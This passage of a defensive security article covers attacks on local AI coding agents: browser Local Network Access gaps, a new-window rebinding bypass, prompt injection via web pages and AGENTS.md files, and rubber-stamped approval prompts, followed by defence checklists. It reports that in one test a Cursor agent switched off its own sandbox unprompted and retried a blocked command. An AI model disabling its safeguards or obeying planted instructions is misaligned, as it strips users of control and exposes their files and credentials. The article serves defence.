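Chrome's developers announce changes in public notices titled *Intent to Ship*. In Chromium's *Intent to Ship* for the original launch, the permission covers only requests from scripts and embedded frames. The discussion under the *Intent to Ship* (2026) for WebSockets mentions several delays in extending the permission to them.

Mozilla's *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox* states that version 149 already applied the permission for people with strict tracking protection, before its gradual rollout. Version 154, which extended the permission to WebSockets, came out on 18 August, according to MDN's *Firefox 154 release notes for developers* (2026).

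| Browser | Requests from scripts and embedded frames | WebSockets | Navigation of a whole window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Version 142, October 2025 | Version 147, April 2026 | Not covered in early 2026 |
| Edge | Version 143 | Planned at launch | Not covered, with no plans at launch |
| Firefox | Version 149 for some users, 151 onwards for the rest | Version 154, August 2026 | Unclear |
| Safari | No permission prompt in July 2026 | No permission prompt in July 2026 | No permission prompt in July 2026 |

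The entries for Edge come from Microsoft's documentation. Edge uses Chrome's engine, so it may have followed Chrome on WebSockets since that documentation was written. In July, Gower (2026) was still adding the basic check to Safari's engine, in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*. Safari users who run a local agent should therefore assume that the agent's own server has to reject hostile pages.

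Firefox users can check whether the protection is on by opening `about:config` and looking for `network.lna.enabled` and `network.lna.blocking`. Both should be "true".

### What the permission leaves open

The largest gap in Chrome's LNA restrictions is that they don't cover navigation of a whole window. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) for a change to background scripts confirms that this was still true in early 2026. An attacker may be able to use this gap for more than a forged GET request. Near the end of his research, Van Ieperen learned of a rebinding attack that gets past the permission by opening a new window, but he didn't test it.

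The attack probably works because the new window loads from the local address after the switch, so the browser treats it as a local page. The attacker's first page has the same origin and can control the new window. The user would see the window open but might not stop the attack in time. Chrome 147 fixed a medium-severity flaw that let a page bypass LNA's navigation restrictions, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5881 chromium-browser* (2026). It isn't clear whether this was the same problem.

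Other gaps depend on where the browser thinks a page comes from:

- Chromium doesn't restrict requests from the local network to loopback. A café's Wi-Fi login page could therefore probe services on a customer's laptop.
- Requests from a page on loopback don't count as local network requests. A malicious project that a coding agent previews on localhost can contact the agent's control server without a prompt.
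- In Chromium, a page that arrives through a proxy takes on the proxy's address. If someone browses through a filtering or debugging program on their own computer, every website may count as loopback.

Browsers may also remember a permission after the reason for granting it has passed, and the draft lets them give a site access to every local service at once. A user who allows a site to contact a printing program might therefore also give it access to an agent. Companies can approve sites in advance or turn the restrictions off. Chrome temporarily let site owners register for an exemption from the HTTPS rule, which helps block rebinding, though such a site still needed the user's permission.

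Van Ieperen's figures make prompt fatigue less of a concern. His crawl recorded 73 attempts to contact local services, or about one for every 600 sites. Chrome's usage counter for WebSocket connections to local addresses was about 0.1%, and Chao thought fraud detection probably inflated that figure. At those rates, most people would rarely see the prompt, and misunderstanding it may be a more likely problem than fatigue.

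WICG describes the permission as a mitigation and writes that developers of local services must still defend against forged requests themselves.

### Which attacks it would have interrupted

LNA has no effect on template attacks or on poisoned content that an agent reads. It doesn't stop a website from planting an AGENTS.md file, because the page saves the file to disk without contacting a local service. LNA's effect on the six attacks through local connections varies.

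- **MCP Inspector.** A current browser would ask before letting a script contact the proxy. But the old proxy ran commands in response to plain GET requests, so an attacker could probably have opened a window at its address instead.
- **CVE-2026-25253.** The permission would not have protected the token. The attacker's page opened the dashboard in a separate window, and the dashboard then sent the token out to a public server, a direction LNA doesn't restrict. The page's next step, a WebSocket to the gateway, would now lead to a prompt.
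- **ClawJacked.** This attack also needed a WebSocket to the gateway. Chrome didn't restrict WebSockets when Oasis published the attack in February, but it would now ask the user before the first guess.
- **Cline Kanban.** Chrome's WebSocket prompt already existed when Oasis published this attack, but Firefox's did not.
- **AutoJack.** A current browser could block the connection, unless the developer had given the agent's browser permission in advance.
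- **NemoClaw.** A browser that follows the draft would refuse the request without a prompt, because the attacker's page had to use unencrypted HTTP. The new-window attack might get around this. Oasis ran its test in Firefox but didn't publish the version, so the test doesn't show whether the permission was active.

The permission would have made most of these attacks harder, and users need only an up-to-date browser to have it. It does not block attacks from other computers on the network, which could also reach MCP Inspector's proxy and NemoClaw's model server.

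### Approval of risky actions

If an attack reaches the agent, an approval prompt may be the last chance to stop it. The prompt works only if it shows what the agent will do, the user reads it, and the attacker can't answer it. In the January attack on OpenClaw, the attacker turned approvals off. Cline turned them off by default. No action in AutoJack needed approval.

Forever Security also studied the browsers built into five coding assistants (Help Net Security, *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, 2026). In Cursor, the researchers' web page showed a button labelled "Start setup" and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the user approved it by pressing Enter once. A user who had just asked for help setting up a project would have had little reason to refuse.

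The same problem affects prompts that ask whether to trust a project folder. Gal Weizman of Forever says that a coding assistant is unusable in an untrusted folder, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'", and that the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". Forever sells protection for agents, and Weizman gives an impression rather than a measurement. But even careful users face the problem he describes, because the prompt appears before they have had a chance to look at the project, and refusing means giving up the tool.

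Anthropic and Microsoft both relied on this prompt when they declined Forever's reports about files that could read the rest of the disk. Anthropic declined the report Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Users can hardly be expected to know what the prompt covers if a vendor can't decide consistently.

Developers can make approval more useful by requesting it less often. If an agent can freely edit files inside its project but needs approval to change its settings or contact a new server, users see few approval requests, and each deserves attention. This only works if something reliable contains the actions that no longer need approval.

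### Limits the agent can't switch off

In Forever's Cursor test, the sandbox blocked the command at first. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page instructed it to. The researchers say the attack depends on the model and doesn't work every time. Weizman says he has seen agents bypass their safeguards in other research too.

A limit that the agent can remove is therefore little more effective than an instruction. The operating system or a separate program has to enforce the limit, as OpenShell does for NemoClaw, and the agent's account must not have permission to change the settings. The same rule would have helped against the AGENTS.md attack, which began with a change to Codex's settings.

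Coding agents usually run under their owner's account, and Forever's other findings show how much that exposes. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, when a developer clicked a link to an HTML file in a malicious project, that file could read the whole disk. VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to confine such pages to the project folder, but the check didn't cover the background scripts a page can start. On the researchers' Mac, the attack located files by reading the hidden index files that macOS writes into folders, then collected keys for logging in to other machines and tokens for publishing software. Neither Codex nor VS Code had a fix by 29 October.

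If the agent had run under a separate account without access to the owner's files, the same page could have read only what that account could read. A virtual machine gives stronger separation because it has its own disk and localhost. A web page in the user's normal browser can't reach the agent's control server at 127.0.0.1 unless the user forwards the port. People often do this to open the agent's dashboard, and the server then needs a login as much as it would without the virtual machine.

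Neither arrangement helps if the user copies all their credentials into it. An agent that fixes bugs in one repository needs a key for that repository alone, preferably one that expires and can't publish a release. These limits work however the attacker got in, including through a template backdoor nobody has noticed. The user can't narrow every credential, though. Claude Code's login token, for example, gave Forever's researchers access to the whole account.

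A list of permitted addresses can stop an agent from sending data to a stranger. It would have blocked the theft of card details in the checkout test and the connection to the false company server in the Claude Code attack. It would probably not have stopped Codex from installing `function-color`, because the package came from npm, a public library that many coding agents need. An attacker can also send stolen data through a permitted service, for example by posting it in a public repository. The list works best for agents with narrow jobs and worst for those that browse the open web.

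None of these studies compared the damage from the same attack with and without such limits. The main argument for the limits is that operating systems and networks enforce them. That is more dependable than relying on the model to avoid harmful actions, but it doesn't show how many people would configure the limits correctly or keep them on.

### Defences compared

The table shows what each defence does when someone has set it up correctly.

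| Defence | Code hidden in a template | Template backdoor | Poisoned content | Web page that reaches a local service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed template engine | Stops known attacks | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Comparing templates with the original | Reveals it, if done before use | Reveals it | No effect | Reveals an altered template afterwards |
| Warnings and markers in the prompt | No effect | Little useful effect | Limited effect | No effect |
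| Random token for every connection | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it, unless the token leaks |
| Fixed lists for the Host and Origin headers | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops most requests from other sites |
| Listening only on 127.0.0.1 | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect, but stops other computers |
| Local Network Access | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocks it or asks the user, with gaps |
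| Separate virtual machine | Protects files outside it | Protects files outside it | Protects files outside it | Stops it if no port is forwarded |
| Narrow credentials | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| List of permitted outside addresses | May stop theft of data | May stop theft of data | May stop theft of data | May stop theft of data |
| Approval of risky actions | No effect | Helps if the user reads it | Helps if the user reads it | Fails if the page can answer or disable it |

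The defences in the upper half address particular flaws. Virtual machines, narrow credentials and outbound limits take more effort to set up, but they help against all four kinds of attack, including attacks nobody has found yet.

### A checklist for users

1. Update the agent, the inference server and the browser. Use at least Chrome 147 or Firefox 154.
2. Check that every local server listens only on 127.0.0.1 and requires a login where it offers one. Use a generated token instead of a password you made up.
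3. Refuse when a website asks to reach other apps and services on your device, unless you know which program it needs and why.
4. Run the agent in a virtual machine or under its own account. Give it only the files and keys its task requires, and limit the addresses it can contact.
5. Don't start an agent in the Downloads folder. Read any AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or rules file in a project before the agent does.
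6. Download models from their publishers where possible, and compare the template of any repackaged copy with the original.
7. Leave approvals and sandboxes on. Take particular care with requests to run a command, change the agent's settings or contact a new server.
8. Look through the agent's settings from time to time for commands, proxies or server addresses that you didn't add. In Claude Code, check `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` in the project's `.claude/settings.json`.

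### A checklist for developers

1. Require a random token on every connection, including WebSockets and connections from the same computer.
2. Check the Host and Origin headers against fixed lists, and never against each other.
3. Listen on 127.0.0.1 by default. If a container needs access, put a proxy with a token in front of the server.
4. Keep sandbox and approval settings where neither the agent nor a remote client can change them.
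5. Render chat templates in an immutable sandbox, and escape role markers in everything the template inserts.
6. Show the exact command or change in each approval prompt, and don't let a single habitual keypress approve it.
7. Record the origin of connections and all failed logins, and publish an advisory with each security fix.
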